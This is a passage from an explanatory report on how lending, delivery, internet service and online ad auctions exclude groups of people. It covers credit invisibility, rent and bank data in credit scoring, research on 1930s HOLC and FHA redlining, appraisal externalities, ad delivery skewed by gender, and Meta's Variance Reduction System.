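Most of the people the correction removed from the invisible group had unscored records, so it only slightly lowered the share of adults without a score in 2010, from 19.3 to 18.4 percent. A lender that requires a score would have refused nearly all of these people either way. Over the following decade, the share without a score fell to 12.5 percent, or about 32 million people.

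Bankers and consumer groups drew different lessons from the new figures. American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was* quotes Kelvin Chen of the Consumer Bankers Association, who compared the number of credit invisible people to the number who are afraid of flying and suggested that the problem might need "case-by-case treatment plans" instead of sweeping campaigns. Jennifer Tescher, head of the Financial Health Network, said that people with a file but no score had become the more important group. Tescher's point seems stronger if the concern is who can borrow, because Chen's comparison covers only the 7.0 million people with no record, while one adult in eight had no score.

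The split also affects which remedies could work. In 2020, about 15 million people had borrowed before, as Covert had, but their records were too old to score. Another scoring formula might work for some of these records, since each company sets its own minimum for what it will score. The 7.0 million people without a record need someone to create one.

Kambara gives no breakdown by income, race or location, so the corrected figures don't show who the remaining people are. According to Tucker, the 2020 census undercounted Black Americans by 3.3 percent and Hispanic Americans by 4.5 percent. The subtraction leaves out anyone who is missing from both the population count and the credit files.

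### When a score exists but says little

A thin credit record can also hurt people who have a score, because the score may be a poor guide to whether they will repay. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used TransUnion credit records for 50 million people from 2009 to 2017 to measure how well mortgage applicants' scores at the time they applied predicted later defaults. Rejected applicants had no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line in the next two years.

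They judged the scores by AUC, which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen person who didn't. AUC is 1 for a perfect score and 0.5 for a useless one. It was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9 percent lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes than for everyone else.

The gap could exist because the scoring formula suits the majority and fits other people badly, or because the records of minority and low-income applicants contain less useful information. To find out, Blattner and Nelson built their own models with data on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. They trained separate models for each group and gave smaller groups more weight. Neither change did much to close the gap, even with machine learning.

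The contents of the records mattered more. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Differences in the length and variety of people's records, and in their past defaults, explained about half the gap in accuracy. The rest came mainly from people with no past defaults. Blattner and Nelson suspected that these people's incomes might be less stable, which would make a first default harder to predict. Adding data on payday loans did not narrow the gap.

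An inaccurate score can lead to a refusal because a sensible lender gives it less weight. In a simplified, invented example, a group of applicants has an average risk of 10 percent, and one applicant's score indicates a risk of 5 percent. If the score is reliable, the lender might give it 80 percent of the weight and the group average 20 percent. The lender then estimates the risk at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 6 percent, and makes the loan. If the applicant's file is thin and the lender gives the score only 30 percent of the weight, the estimate is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 10, or 8.5 percent, and the lender refuses.

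Noise can also help people. If the group's average risk were 6 percent, an applicant whose score indicated 11 percent would get an estimate of 10 percent with the reliable score and 7.5 percent with the unreliable one. That person would get a loan because of the thin file. Poor data therefore does the most harm to safe borrowers in groups that lenders consider risky on average.

In Blattner and Nelson's simulation of American mortgage lending, making scores equally precise for everyone cut the gaps in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people whom a lender with good information should have approved anyway. The simulation leaves out changes in interest rates, so it doesn't show whether the newly approved borrowers could afford the loans. It also assumes that someone has already found the missing information, which is the main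 difficulty in practice.

### Rent as a credit record

Rent payments are an obvious source of data, since many people without a score pay rent every month. Newer scoring formulas from FICO and its competitor VantageScore count rent, but only if someone reports it to a credit bureau. The Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, cites a survey in which 13 percent of renters had their rent reported in 2025.

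The best evidence on the effects of rent reporting comes from a randomized trial by the Urban Institute, a research organization. According to GlobeSt's *Rent reporting emerges as a must have amenity for credit conscious renters* (2025), tenants of several affordable housing providers volunteered for the trial. The researchers had only on-time payments reported, starting immediately for one group and four months later for the other. Reporting made tenants much more likely to have a VantageScore credit score and to reach a score of at least 601, which the study called "near-prime". Both effects were statistically significant.

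A new score does not guarantee a loan. A tenant who reaches 601 is still below the minimum of about 620 that many mortgage lenders use. The score may help in other ways, since landlords look at scores too, as Harati (2025) points out in *Rent Reporting Can Positively Impact Credit Visibility and Credit Scores Among Renters*. The tenants in the trial had volunteered, and people who expect to pay on time have more reason to volunteer, so a program that enrolled everyone might have weaker results.

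The companies that sell credit scores give very different impressions of how many people rent data could help. National Mortgage Professional's *Millions More Would Be Mortgage-Ready If Their Rental Payments Were Reported* describes a VantageScore analysis, which found that credit invisible renters would average 654 if their on-time rent payments counted, and that 99.7 percent would score at least 620. But FICO's *Has the Reporting of Rental Data to the Credit Reporting Agencies Increased?* found that only 0.07 percent of all scorable cases were people with no other credit account who had a score because of rent data. If the CFPB's figure of about 225 million scored adults is a fair guide, that is roughly 160,000 people.

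The two findings are compatible because VantageScore estimated what would happen if credit bureaus received the payments, while FICO counted the people whose payments the bureaus had already received. FICO also found that 0.06 percent of scorable consumers had only rental accounts and a score of 620 or more, so most renters scored on rental accounts alone seem to have reached 620. The main obstacle at present is that so little rent gets reported to the bureaus.

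That may be changing. According to VantageScore's *New analysis finds millions of renters become mortgage eligible*, the agency that oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac approved VantageScore in July 2025 for the mortgages they guarantee. National Mortgage News' *Tenant self-reporting grows as GSEs add rent-based score* reports that a California law now requires landlords to offer to report on-time rent payments. PYMNTS's *Rent Payments Push Credit Scores Into a New Era* says rent reporting could change the scores of roughly 60 percent of American renters, though it would not necessarily raise them.

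Whether reporting hurts anyone depends largely on what landlords report. If they report missed payments as well, tenants who fall behind will have lower scores. Reporting only on-time payments protects these tenants but makes the data less informative, because a lender cannot tell whether a missing month means the tenant paid late or the landlord stopped reporting. If lenders find that such scores predict repayment poorly, they may give them little weight, as in the thin-file example.

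Someone also has to pay for the reporting. Tucker cites one company that charges renters $5 a month and warns that forcing landlords to report could raise rents. The cost is hardest to justify for small landlords with informal arrangements, whose tenants may be among those who most need a record.

### What bank accounts can add

A bank account shows things that a credit report leaves out, such as a person's income, savings and regular bills. The Federal Reserve suggests that lenders could look at overdrafts instead of missed payments, and at the age of the account instead of the length of the credit history. Software can now do this quickly, which lowers the cost of the check in the example at the start of this section. Some lenders could then serve applicants they used to refuse without checking.

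In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, Zhao and Cochran (2025) tested how much bank data would change lending decisions. They did the study for the nonprofit FinRegLab, with funding from JP Morgan Chase and Capital One. They began with 750,266 people who had opened a new credit account in 2018 or 2019, built models with and without bank data, and compared the predictions with actual defaults in the first year. Then they simulated a cautious lender that approves only people with a predicted default risk of 3 percent or less.

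Adding bank data to an ordinary credit score raised approvals from 65.2 to 66.2 percent overall. But the gain went to better-off people, and approvals for people with low to moderate incomes fell.

| What the model uses | Approved, low to moderate income | Approved, higher income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit score | 41.4% | 69.7% |
| Credit score and bank data | 38.2% | 71.5% |
| Full credit report | 40.3% | 69.9% |
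| Full credit report and bank data | 38.5% | 70.8% |
| Full credit report, machine learning | 43.0% | 72.3% |
| Full credit report and bank data, machine learning | 42.0% | 73.1% |

With the more accurate model, which added bank data, the lender approved 5.2 percent of the lower-income applicants who defaulted, down from 6.2 percent with the credit score alone. But even if one in ten of the applicants had defaulted, this would explain only about 0.1 of the 3.2 percentage point fall in approvals. Nearly all of the net loss fell on people who did not default in the first year. This is expected with a 3 percent limit, because almost everyone just above the limit repays.

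Machine learning did more for lower-income applicants than bank data did. With both machine learning and bank data, their approval rate was 42.0 percent, compared with 40.3 percent for the standard model without bank data. Higher-income applicants gained more, so the gap in approval rates grew slightly, from about 29.6 to 31.1 percentage points. This fits Blattner and Nelson's finding that better models don't remove the difference in accuracy between groups.

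The study can't show what bank data would do for people without credit scores, because Zhao and Cochran excluded them to compare every model with a credit score. Everyone in the sample had also just obtained credit. Zhao and Cochran believe the results would have been stronger with more people who had little or no credit history, but they acknowledge that their data can't confirm this. A lender that now rejects every unscored applicant can't approve fewer of them, so useful information about them should help at least some.

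Zhao and Cochran estimate that bank data could make it possible to score between 18 million and 40 million adults. They assume that 50 million people have no score, a number they derived from the CFPB's old percentages for 2010. The corrected count for 2020 is about 32 million. If all of the 6.4 percent of adults without a bank account are among those 32 million, about 16 million unscored people have an account that a lender could examine. If 80 percent of unscored people have one, which is Zhao and Cochran's more hopeful assumption, the number is about 26 million. Lenders would find some of these people too risky for a loan.

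The Federal Reserve warns that many of these models are also too new to have gone through a full economic cycle, so lenders don't know how well they will work in a recession. Neither bank data nor rent reporting would be much help to a family like the one José Quiñónez grew up in, which had no bank account and paid its bills in cash.

### When it is safer to be unseen

People may also have good reasons not to want a fuller record. Applicants who share their bank data let a lender see how they spend, and the Federal Reserve notes that some may not understand how their spending data affects the decision. Tucker observes in a 2023 paper that people at high risk of illness may find it easier to get health insurance if the insurer cannot predict that risk. Tucker also notes that during the Nazi persecution of Romani and Sinti people, unusual naming practices and frequent moves made some harder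 to identify and saved many lives.

The 2025 proposal gives the example of US immigration authorities, who use a Palantir case management system to find undocumented people, and someone the system cannot identify is better off. Tucker would therefore apply the proposal only where a prediction benefits the person it concerns, and would exempt people who choose to leave no data. Both limits are hard to apply in lending. A prediction helps the safe applicants in a group and may harm the risky ones, and the lender doesn't know which is which until it has made the prediction. A blank file also looks the same whether someone avoided credit on purpose or never had the chance to use it, so the lender would have to ask applicants which it was.

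## When people are judged by their neighborhood: redlining

When an applicant has no credit history, a lender can look up what homes on their street sell for and how many nearby borrowers have defaulted, and use those figures instead. But the figures describe the neighbors, so a person who would repay can be denied a loan because of where they live. The best-known American case involves two federal agencies that began grading neighborhoods in the 1930s.

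### Two agencies and their maps

During the Great Depression, roughly 40 percent of American home borrowers fell behind on their mortgages. In 1933 the federal government created the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), which bought loans close to foreclosure and gave borrowers easier terms. By June 1936 it had refinanced about a million loans. This gave it a large stake in house prices, and between 1935 and 1940 its staff mapped more than 200 cities to show how risky mortgages were in each neighborhood.

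*The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023) describes how HOLC staff consulted local real estate brokers and lenders, divided each city into areas, and graded each area on its housing, its amenities, and the incomes, race and ethnicity of its residents.

| Grade and color | Type of area | What lenders typically did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, green | New and well planned, with land still to build on | Lent up to 75–80% of a home's appraised value |
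| B, blue | Fully built, still good but no longer the newest | Stayed 10–15% under their limit |
| C, yellow | Aging, with poor upkeep or a "lower grade population" moving in | Lent more cautiously |
| D, red | Areas where the changes under way in C had already happened | Lent on the strictest terms or refused |

Race sometimes decided a neighborhood's grade. One red area in Tacoma, Washington, might have been a low yellow if Black and foreign families had not lived there, according to a form quoted in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021).

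The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), founded in 1934, insured private lenders against losses on new mortgages. In return, lenders had to offer lower interest rates, longer terms and smaller down payments. By 1949 the FHA insured the mortgages on about a third of newly built homes. Under its 1934 manual, staff had to lower a property's rating, or reject the property, if "undesirable racial or nationality groups" might move into the area.

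The FHA also had more precise information than the HOLC. By the end of 1935, relief agencies had collected data on every block in about 150 cities, including residents' race. FHA instructions from that year called for maps marking each block where at least 10 percent of households were not white. The HOLC tried to keep its maps inside the government, but the FHA publicized its methods and worked closely with lenders, who knew which neighborhoods it would accept.

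The FHA later destroyed its records of where it had insured loans. For *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021) reconstructed those records from county land records in three cities and identified borrowers' race by matching names and addresses to the census. They matched 66 to 78 percent of the FHA borrowers, so the last column may miss a few people.

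| City | Black share of homeowners, 1930 | Black share of HOLC borrowers | FHA loans | FHA loans to Black borrowers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baltimore | 4% | About 10% | 3,540 | 25 |
| Peoria | 1.5% | 1.3% | 556 | 0 |
| Greensboro | 22.9% | 21.5% | 238 | 1 |

The Home Owners' Loan Corporation, which drew the famous redlining maps, lent to Black homeowners roughly in proportion to their numbers, or more, while the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) almost entirely left them out.

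### Comparing homes on two sides of a line

Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder studied how a low grade affected a neighborhood, using maps of 149 cities and census data from 1910 to 2010. They compared places on opposite sides of the same boundary, within a quarter of a mile of it, because D areas were poorer than C areas to begin with and comparing the two as a whole would reveal little about the grade's effect.

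Even these close neighbors differed before the maps existed. In 1930 the Black share of the population was already about 6 percentage points higher on the D side, and the gap had been growing since 1910. Aaronson and colleagues therefore laid a half-mile grid over each city and picked out grid lines that the HOLC had not used as boundaries. They gave the most weight to lines whose two sides differed as much, and were diverging as fast, as those of a real boundary. If the maps had no effect, the gaps across both kinds of line should have changed similarly after 1930.

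The gap in the Black share of the population across the real boundaries between C and D areas rose to 11.3 percentage points in 1970 and was still 3.4 points in 2010. Across the comparison lines, it fell to about zero by 1960. House values were about 16 percent lower on the D side in 1930 and 27 percent lower in 1980, while the gap in house values across the comparison lines was gone by 1950. Home ownership stayed 3 to 4 percentage points lower on the D side until 1980, then partly recovered.

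Yellow (C) areas were harmed too. Almost no Black families lived in either B or C areas in 1930, but by 1970 the Black share was more than 8 percentage points higher on the C side of the boundaries between them. From 1990 to 2010, home ownership was 7 to 8 percentage points lower on the C side, a larger and more lasting gap than the one between C and D.

Some boundaries were probably arbitrary, for example because the HOLC needed a street to close off an area on the map. When Aaronson and colleagues looked only at the boundaries that were least likely according to their statistical model, the two sides were nearly identical before the maps were drawn and diverged afterward. Most results were similar to their main estimates, but the 2010 gap in home ownership between B and C areas was only half as large.

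They also compared cities just above and below 40,000 people, the minimum population for the HOLC to map a city. In 1930, 48 percent of households owned their homes in 27 mapped cities just above the cutoff, compared with 46 percent in 26 unmapped cities just below it. By 1980 the figures were 55 and 58 percent, a swing of 5 percentage points against the mapped cities. There was no similar swing between cities just above and below 25,000 people, where the HOLC had no cutoff.

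Aaronson and colleagues estimate that the maps account for 15 to 30 percent of the difference in home ownership between whole C and D areas from 1950 to 1980, and 40 percent of the difference in house values. They attribute these effects to scarce credit, which lowered house prices and gave owners less reason to maintain homes worth less than they would cost to rebuild. Some families who couldn't get a mortgage bought their homes on contract. They usually paid more interest, owned none of the home until the final payment, and could lose everything they had paid if they missed a payment.

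### Did the maps steer lending?

Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues argue that the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) mostly recorded existing differences between neighborhoods. In the large northern cities they studied, over 97 percent of Black residents lived in areas that the HOLC later colored red, but 82 percent of the people in those areas were white. If the HOLC had marked down Black neighborhoods because of race alone, the Black neighborhoods in red areas should have been better off than the white ones. Instead, the Black neighborhoods were poorer and had cheaper homes.

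Black households clustered just inside the red (D) areas, which suggests some bias in where the mapmakers drew the lines. Moving every boundary 100 meters inward would have shifted about 20 percent of Black households in D areas into C areas. Moving only the unusual cluster would have shifted far fewer. Fishback and colleagues conclude that bias in drawing the maps explains 4 to 20 percent of the concentration of Black households in red areas. They attribute the rest to earlier discrimination in jobs, schools and housing, which had left Black families few other places to live.

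If HOLC staff drew boundaries along streets where the two sides were about to diverge for reasons the census didn't record, the comparison lines can't show what would have happened without the maps. The staff do seem to have judged trends well, since house prices held up better during the 1930s in areas they rated as improving than in areas they rated as declining. But they made most of these ratings late in the decade, so part of their success was hindsight.

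The staff's foresight can't easily explain the difference between mapped and unmapped cities, but another federal program might explain some of it. In 1942 the Census Bureau published block-by-block data, including race, for cities with more than 50,000 people. A city just above 40,000 in 1930 was more likely to have passed 50,000 than a city just below it.

The HOLC's maps could affect lending only if lenders or insurers used them. The HOLC had made about 90 percent of its loans before the mapping began. The FHA received copies of the maps, perhaps as early as 1937, but from 1935 onward it avoided the areas of Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro that the HOLC would later grade D. Fishback and colleagues found little change in this pattern after the HOLC finished its maps of those cities in 1937 and 1938.

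In *The Long-run Effects of the 1930s Redlining Maps on Children*, Aaronson, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) reply that the FHA's few loans in D areas fell to almost none after 1937, so the maps may have had a modest influence. They also accept that their results can be read more broadly as a proxy for the effects of federal redlining in general. On that reading, redlining also harmed the next generation. Children who lived on the lower-graded side of a boundary in 1940 got about 0.2 fewer years of schooling and earned about 2.9 percent lower wages as adults. The vast majority of these children were white.

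To measure the maps' effects, Hynsjö and Perdoni (2024), in *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination*, trained a machine learning model to grade neighborhoods as the HOLC had. The model matched the HOLC's grades about 90 percent of the time, and they used it to draw maps for cities too small for the HOLC to have mapped. They then compared D areas in mapped cities with areas the model graded D in unmapped ones. By 1940, property values in the mapped D areas were about 8 percent lower than expected, and the Black share of residents was 1.3 percentage points higher. The effect on property values lasted until the early 1980s. The study covers only smaller cities, but it doesn't depend on comparing the two sides of a boundary.

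The FHA's exclusion of Black neighborhoods is well established and doesn't depend on the HOLC maps. There is also good evidence that low-graded areas did worse for decades than places that had looked similar in 1930. It is much less certain how much of this damage came from the HOLC maps and how much from the FHA and private lenders, who were already avoiding many of the same areas.

### How much was profit and how much prejudice

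Redlining is evidence about the effects of a profit objective only to the extent that it came from seeking profit or avoiding losses. The FHA did not seek profit, but the law allowed it to insure only "economically sound" loans, so it too had a reason to avoid losses. Its staff believed that house prices fell when Black families moved into white neighborhoods. Fishback, Rose and colleagues cite later research that supports this belief, given the racial hostility of the time. An insurer with no racial views could therefore have refused the same loans because of how white homebuyers would behave, much as the firm in Jin's model could profit by copying a prejudiced interviewer.

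But savings and loan associations, lenders that specialized in home mortgages, kept lending in places the FHA refused, even though their leaders shared its beliefs about race and property values. They adjusted the down payment and the length of the loan to the risk, so some loans there could be profitable despite the expected losses. The FHA might have struggled to copy this approach while building a new national system, but its blanket refusals went beyond what was needed to avoid losses.

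Becker's argument that prejudiced lenders lose business applied only partly here. Savings and loan associations could lend to borrowers the FHA rejected, but could not easily match the terms of federally insured loans. White suburbs got the cheaper credit, and competition could not fully correct the difference.

Morgan Park, a prosperous Baltimore neighborhood next to a Black college, was an exception. In 1940, 11 of its 26 Black homeowners had FHA-insured loans. Legal covenants restricted the neighborhood to Black residents, and its streets did not connect with those of the white neighborhood next door. The exception shows that the FHA could accept well-off Black borrowers if it expected their neighborhood to stay segregated.

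The white residents of red areas are better evidence on whether lenders were trying to avoid losses. Nearly half the white people in the cities that Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues studied lived in areas that were later graded D, mostly because the housing was cheap and incomes were low. An unprejudiced lender would have had reasons to be cautious there, and also in the many Black neighborhoods that earlier discrimination had made poor. No one has worked out what share of refusals came from prejudice and what share from avoiding losses. The estimate of 4 to 20 percent covers only how the HOLC drew its maps, not why lenders turned people down.

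### How a shortage of sales can keep lenders away

The economists William Lang and Leonard Nakamura showed in 1993 how redlining can continue even if no lender is prejudiced. Ding (2014) sets out their argument in *Information Externalities and Residential Mortgage Lending in the Hardest Hit Housing Market*. A mortgage lender needs to know what a home is worth because it may have to sell the home if the borrower defaults. Appraisers estimate this from recent sales nearby. If there are few, the estimate is less certain, and the lender asks for a larger down payment or refuses the loan. Fewer people can then buy, which leaves even fewer sales to guide the next appraisal.

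An invented example shows how this can trap a neighborhood. Suppose each recent sale gives an estimate of a home's value that is typically off by 20 percent. If an appraiser averages *n* sales, the errors partly cancel out and the average is typically off by 20/√*n* percent. A cautious lender keeps the loan below the appraised value by twice this error, so on a home appraised at $100,000, the largest loan in dollars is

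100,000 × (1 − 0.4/√*n*)

| Sales last year | Typical error | Largest loan | Down payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 5% | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | 10% | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 | 20% | $60,000 | $40,000 |

Suppose two neighborhoods have identical homes and differ only in their past sales. In each, 16 families want to buy every year. All of them have at least $10,000 saved, but only three have more than $20,000. The first neighborhood had 16 sales last year, so all 16 families can buy, and the same can happen next year. The second had only four sales, perhaps because a local factory had closed for a while, so only three families can buy. The down payment there then rises to about $23,100, and sales may fall again.

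A lender could break this cycle by making more loans in the second neighborhood. But it would bear the extra risk alone, while its competitors could use the new sale prices for free. Economists call this kind of benefit to outsiders an externality. Each lender does better by waiting for another to go first, so all of them may stay away from a neighborhood where lending would eventually be profitable. Because competitors can use the new sale prices, one lender's loans can also draw in other lenders, and the economist Neil Bhutta later found signs of this.

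The same process could have turned the FHA's prejudice into a business reason for other lenders to stay away. *Pockets of Poverty* (Appel and Nickerson, 2016) points out that when some lenders refused to serve an area, others might have stepped in, but a lack of past sales could also have discouraged them. In 1937 a Baltimore lender said that an FHA-insured mortgage gave local institutions "a gauge" for judging loans on other properties in the same block. Local institutions did not have that gauge in blocks the FHA avoided.

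Ding tested the theory on 66,238 applications for home purchase loans in the Detroit area in 2010 and 2011, after the housing crash. If buyers in a neighborhood had taken out five or fewer mortgages the year before, the odds of a denial were 32 percent higher. A lender that would otherwise deny 20 percent of applicants would deny about 25 percent. More than 30 percent of the area's neighborhoods had that few mortgages, including nearly all of those in the city of Detroit.

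Foreclosures made the problem worse, because appraisers sometimes had few ordinary sales to compare with a home. In Grandmont Rosedale, one of Detroit's stronger neighborhoods, appraisals in early 2011 averaged 10 percent less than the price the buyer and seller had agreed on. The low appraisals nearly always ended the sale or forced the seller to accept less.

Ding's results fit the theory but don't prove that neighborhoods get stuck, because areas with few sales may also have had riskier borrowers. Ding describes an earlier study with fuller information on applicants' creditworthiness. It found that a lack of sales affected about 10 percent of applications, in neighborhoods with fewer than 20 sales a year, but its sample had only 2,065 loans.

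Jiang and Zhang, in *Collateral Value Uncertainty and Mortgage Credit Provision*, found a similar pattern in the homes themselves. Older and less standardized houses are harder to value, and their buyers get smaller loans relative to the price, pay higher interest rates and face more rejections. In their model, uncertain appraisals explain most of the effect on loan size and failed mortgages, while the higher interest rates come mainly from lenders' worries about what they could recover after a default. Better information about property values could therefore help some buyers even if their credit records stayed the same.

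### Delivery zones and internet speeds

Companies outside lending also make decisions by area, because much of the cost of a delivery route or an internet cable depends on the whole neighborhood. Bloomberg's 2016 investigation of Amazon, which revealed the gap around Roxbury, compared the ZIP codes that got same-day delivery with census data. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with the service. Amazon said it considered the number of Prime members in an area, the distance to its warehouses and whether delivery companies could serve the area.

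A rule based on the number of existing members can keep excluding the same area. People have less reason to join Prime where it offers less, so membership stays low and the area continues to look unprofitable. Soon after the report, Amazon added Roxbury, the Bronx and the South Side of Chicago. This suggests the company could afford to serve them, although the bad publicity had also given it a new reason to do so.

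In December 2024 the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued Amazon, alleging that in 2022 it had secretly stopped using its own fastest delivery system in two mostly Black ZIP codes while still charging residents the full Prime fee. According to the lawsuit, 24 percent of Prime packages there arrived within two days in 2023, compared with about three-quarters in the rest of the city. Amazon said it had switched to outside carriers because of attacks on its drivers and denied deceiving customers. If that explanation is correct, Amazon was responding to a real danger to its drivers, but customers still paid the same price for worse service.

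The Markup, a news site that investigates technology companies, found a similar difference in internet service in 2022. Its reporters entered addresses into the websites of AT&T, Verizon, CenturyLink and EarthLink and collected more than 800,000 offers in 38 cities. All four companies offered some neighborhoods speeds below 25 megabits per second for the same price as speeds of at least 200 in others. The areas with the worst offers had lower incomes in about nine out of ten cities and were the least white in two-thirds of the cities with enough data to compare. In all 22 cities with digitized HOLC maps, the worst offers went disproportionately to areas the HOLC had graded low.

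AT&T called the analysis flawed because it left out a federal discount program and the company's own low-cost plan. CenturyLink also rejected the method and denied redlining. A discount can lower the price of a slow connection without making it faster. The federal program also ran out of money in 2024.

Network upgrade costs can produce this pattern without any racial motive. In a hypothetical example, new cable for a street of 100 homes costs $100,000, and each subscriber brings in $2,500 over the cable's life, after other costs. The company needs 40 subscribers to break even. If it expects 45 on one street and 35 on another, it upgrades only the first, and the 35 households who would have paid keep the old service. If the company predicts demand from how many people buy the current slow service, that poor service may itself make the second street look like a bad investment.

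In November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates internet providers, adopted rules against unequal access based on income or race, even if unintended. The rules allowed for genuine technical or economic limits, so a provider could still defend slow service by showing that an upgrade was not economically feasible. Industry groups challenged the rules in court.

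## When people are never invited to apply

People who never receive an offer may not know that it exists, whereas a household with slow internet can at least look up what the company sells a few streets away. Finding customers costs money, so companies choose whom to approach before anyone has applied.

American credit card companies have long used *prescreening*. A lender gives a credit bureau conditions, such as a score above 700 and no recent missed payments, and the bureau supplies the names of people who meet them. The lender then mails those people an offer. Covert's dozens of offers probably came from lists like these, which cannot include anyone without a credit record.

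Inviting people to apply can lose money even when serving them would be profitable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a letter costs $1 and each new customer brings in $150. If 1 percent of a group responds, the lender earns 50 cents per letter. If only 0.5 percent of another group responds, the lender loses 25 cents per letter and stops writing to that group, even though each customer from it would also have brought in $150.

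A company can give an online advertising platform a list of its best customers and ask it to find similar people. If those customers are mostly well off, the people it advertises to next probably will be too. In 2019 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a case with the National Fair Housing Alliance and agreed to measures against discriminatory advertising. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later audit that still found demographic bias in Meta's tools for finding similar people.

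### How an auction can skip a group

When someone opens a page on a social network, the platform typically runs an instant auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Meta ranks the competing ads by this formula, according to Imana and colleagues:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad.

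Suppose a jobs website and a homeware shop compete to show ads to two users, Anna and Ben, and the ads have equal quality scores. The jobs site bids 20 cents per click for everyone. The shop earns $5 per sale. Its software calculates from past purchases that 6 percent of clicks from people like Anna lead to a sale, compared with 3 percent from people like Ben, so it bids 30 cents for Anna's click and 15 cents for Ben's.

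| | Anna | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of clicking the jobs ad | 0.20% | 0.18% |
| Jobs site's bid, per 1,000 showings | $0.40 | $0.36 |
| Chance of clicking the shop's ad | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Shop's bid, per 1,000 showings | $0.60 | $0.30 |
| Ad that wins | Shop | Jobs site |

Anna is more likely than Ben to click on the jobs ad, but only Ben sees it.

The jobs site could instead set a budget of $100 and let the platform choose its bids. If the winner pays just enough to beat the other bidder, a click from someone like Anna costs 30 cents and a click from someone like Ben costs about 17 cents. The budget buys 333 clicks from people like Anna or 600 from people like Ben. Software that minimizes the cost per click will spend the whole budget on people like Ben if there are enough of them. The software needs no data on gender to do this, but if most people with Anna's shopping habits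 are women, the ad will go mostly to men.

### Who saw the ads for science careers

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found this pattern in a real campaign. They ran a Facebook ad in 191 countries for a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and math. The ad was open to all adults, with the same maximum bid for men and women. Men saw it about 2.5 million times and women about 2.0 million times. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men got 45 percent more showings than women.

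Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it (0.167 percent of showings, compared with 0.131 percent), so the platform was not simply showing it less to people who would ignore it. Women were also the majority of Facebook's American users, at 54 percent. The gap between the numbers of men and women reached was not related to a country's wealth or to World Bank measures of women's education, employment and equality.

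The most likely explanation was price. Facebook's suggested bids averaged 45 cents per click and were about 5 cents higher for women, with the largest differences between the ages of 25 and 44. The website paid almost exactly the same for men's and women's clicks, about 12 cents, probably because its maximum bid was fixed, so it lost many of the more expensive auctions for women. Data from an online retailer suggest why other advertisers might pay more to reach women: after clicking on its ads, women were more likely than men to put something in their shopping cart.

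Lambrecht and Tucker also ran smaller tests in the United States on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter, and men saw the ad more often on all three. Women received about one in seven of the showings on Instagram, though men there were also more likely to click. The evidence for the price explanation is only suggestive, because the researchers tested a single ad and could not see other advertisers' bids.

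In this case, women were more expensive to reach because other companies wanted their attention, and more competition for it would have widened the gap. Becker's argument that competition punishes discrimination doesn't apply here, because it depends on the people whom prejudiced firms reject becoming cheaper to hire, which gives other firms a reason to hire them.

Price is only one cause of such gaps. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapieżyński et al., 2019) showed that Facebook delivered ads unevenly even when advertisers chose a broad audience. An ad's budget and content both had a significant effect on who saw it. A small budget may run out before the platform reaches the more expensive users. The platform also uses an ad's content to predict which groups will find it relevant, and these predictions can follow stereotypes. In one test, more than 80 percent of the people who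 received a bodybuilding ad were men.

### What Meta changed

In June 2022 Meta settled a housing discrimination case with the US government. According to the Justice Department, it paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time. It also stopped using one of its tools for finding similar people to show housing ads to and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. The settlement provided for court oversight through June 27, 2026.

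The system compares who sees a housing ad with who could have seen it. Suppose women account for half of all recent ad showings among the users an advertiser has chosen, but only 40 percent of the showings of one ad. The variance is then 10 percent, the share of that ad's showings that would have to move from men to women to match the overall split. The system adjusts the ad's bids for particular users to reduce the variance. Of the ads with at least 1,000 showings, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10 percent for 91.7 percent by gender and 81 percent by estimated race.

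These targets leave room for evasion. They count showings instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced. They also give small and large ads equal weight. Imana and colleagues used data on political ads to estimate that Meta could meet the 81 percent target while exempting the largest ads, which account for 79 percent of all showings. They did not find that Meta had done this.

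To test Meta's system, researchers ran 36 pairs of identical ads for things like golf, hair products and college courses, and labeled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was always above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. The researchers had to estimate Meta's baseline from the ads that ran with the system on, which may make the system look more effective than it is.

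However, ads with the system on reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12 percent more. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. So an advertiser with a fixed budget can end up with a more balanced audience because fewer people in every group see the ad.

Meta also applies the system voluntarily to job and credit ads, where it seems to have much less effect. Without the system, 60 to 65 percent of the hair product ad's showings went to Black users. The share fell to about 43 or 44 percent when the researchers labeled it a housing ad, but only to between 55 and 60 percent when they labeled it a job or credit ad. The settlement did not set targets for job or credit ads.

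### What happens when the advertiser wants balance

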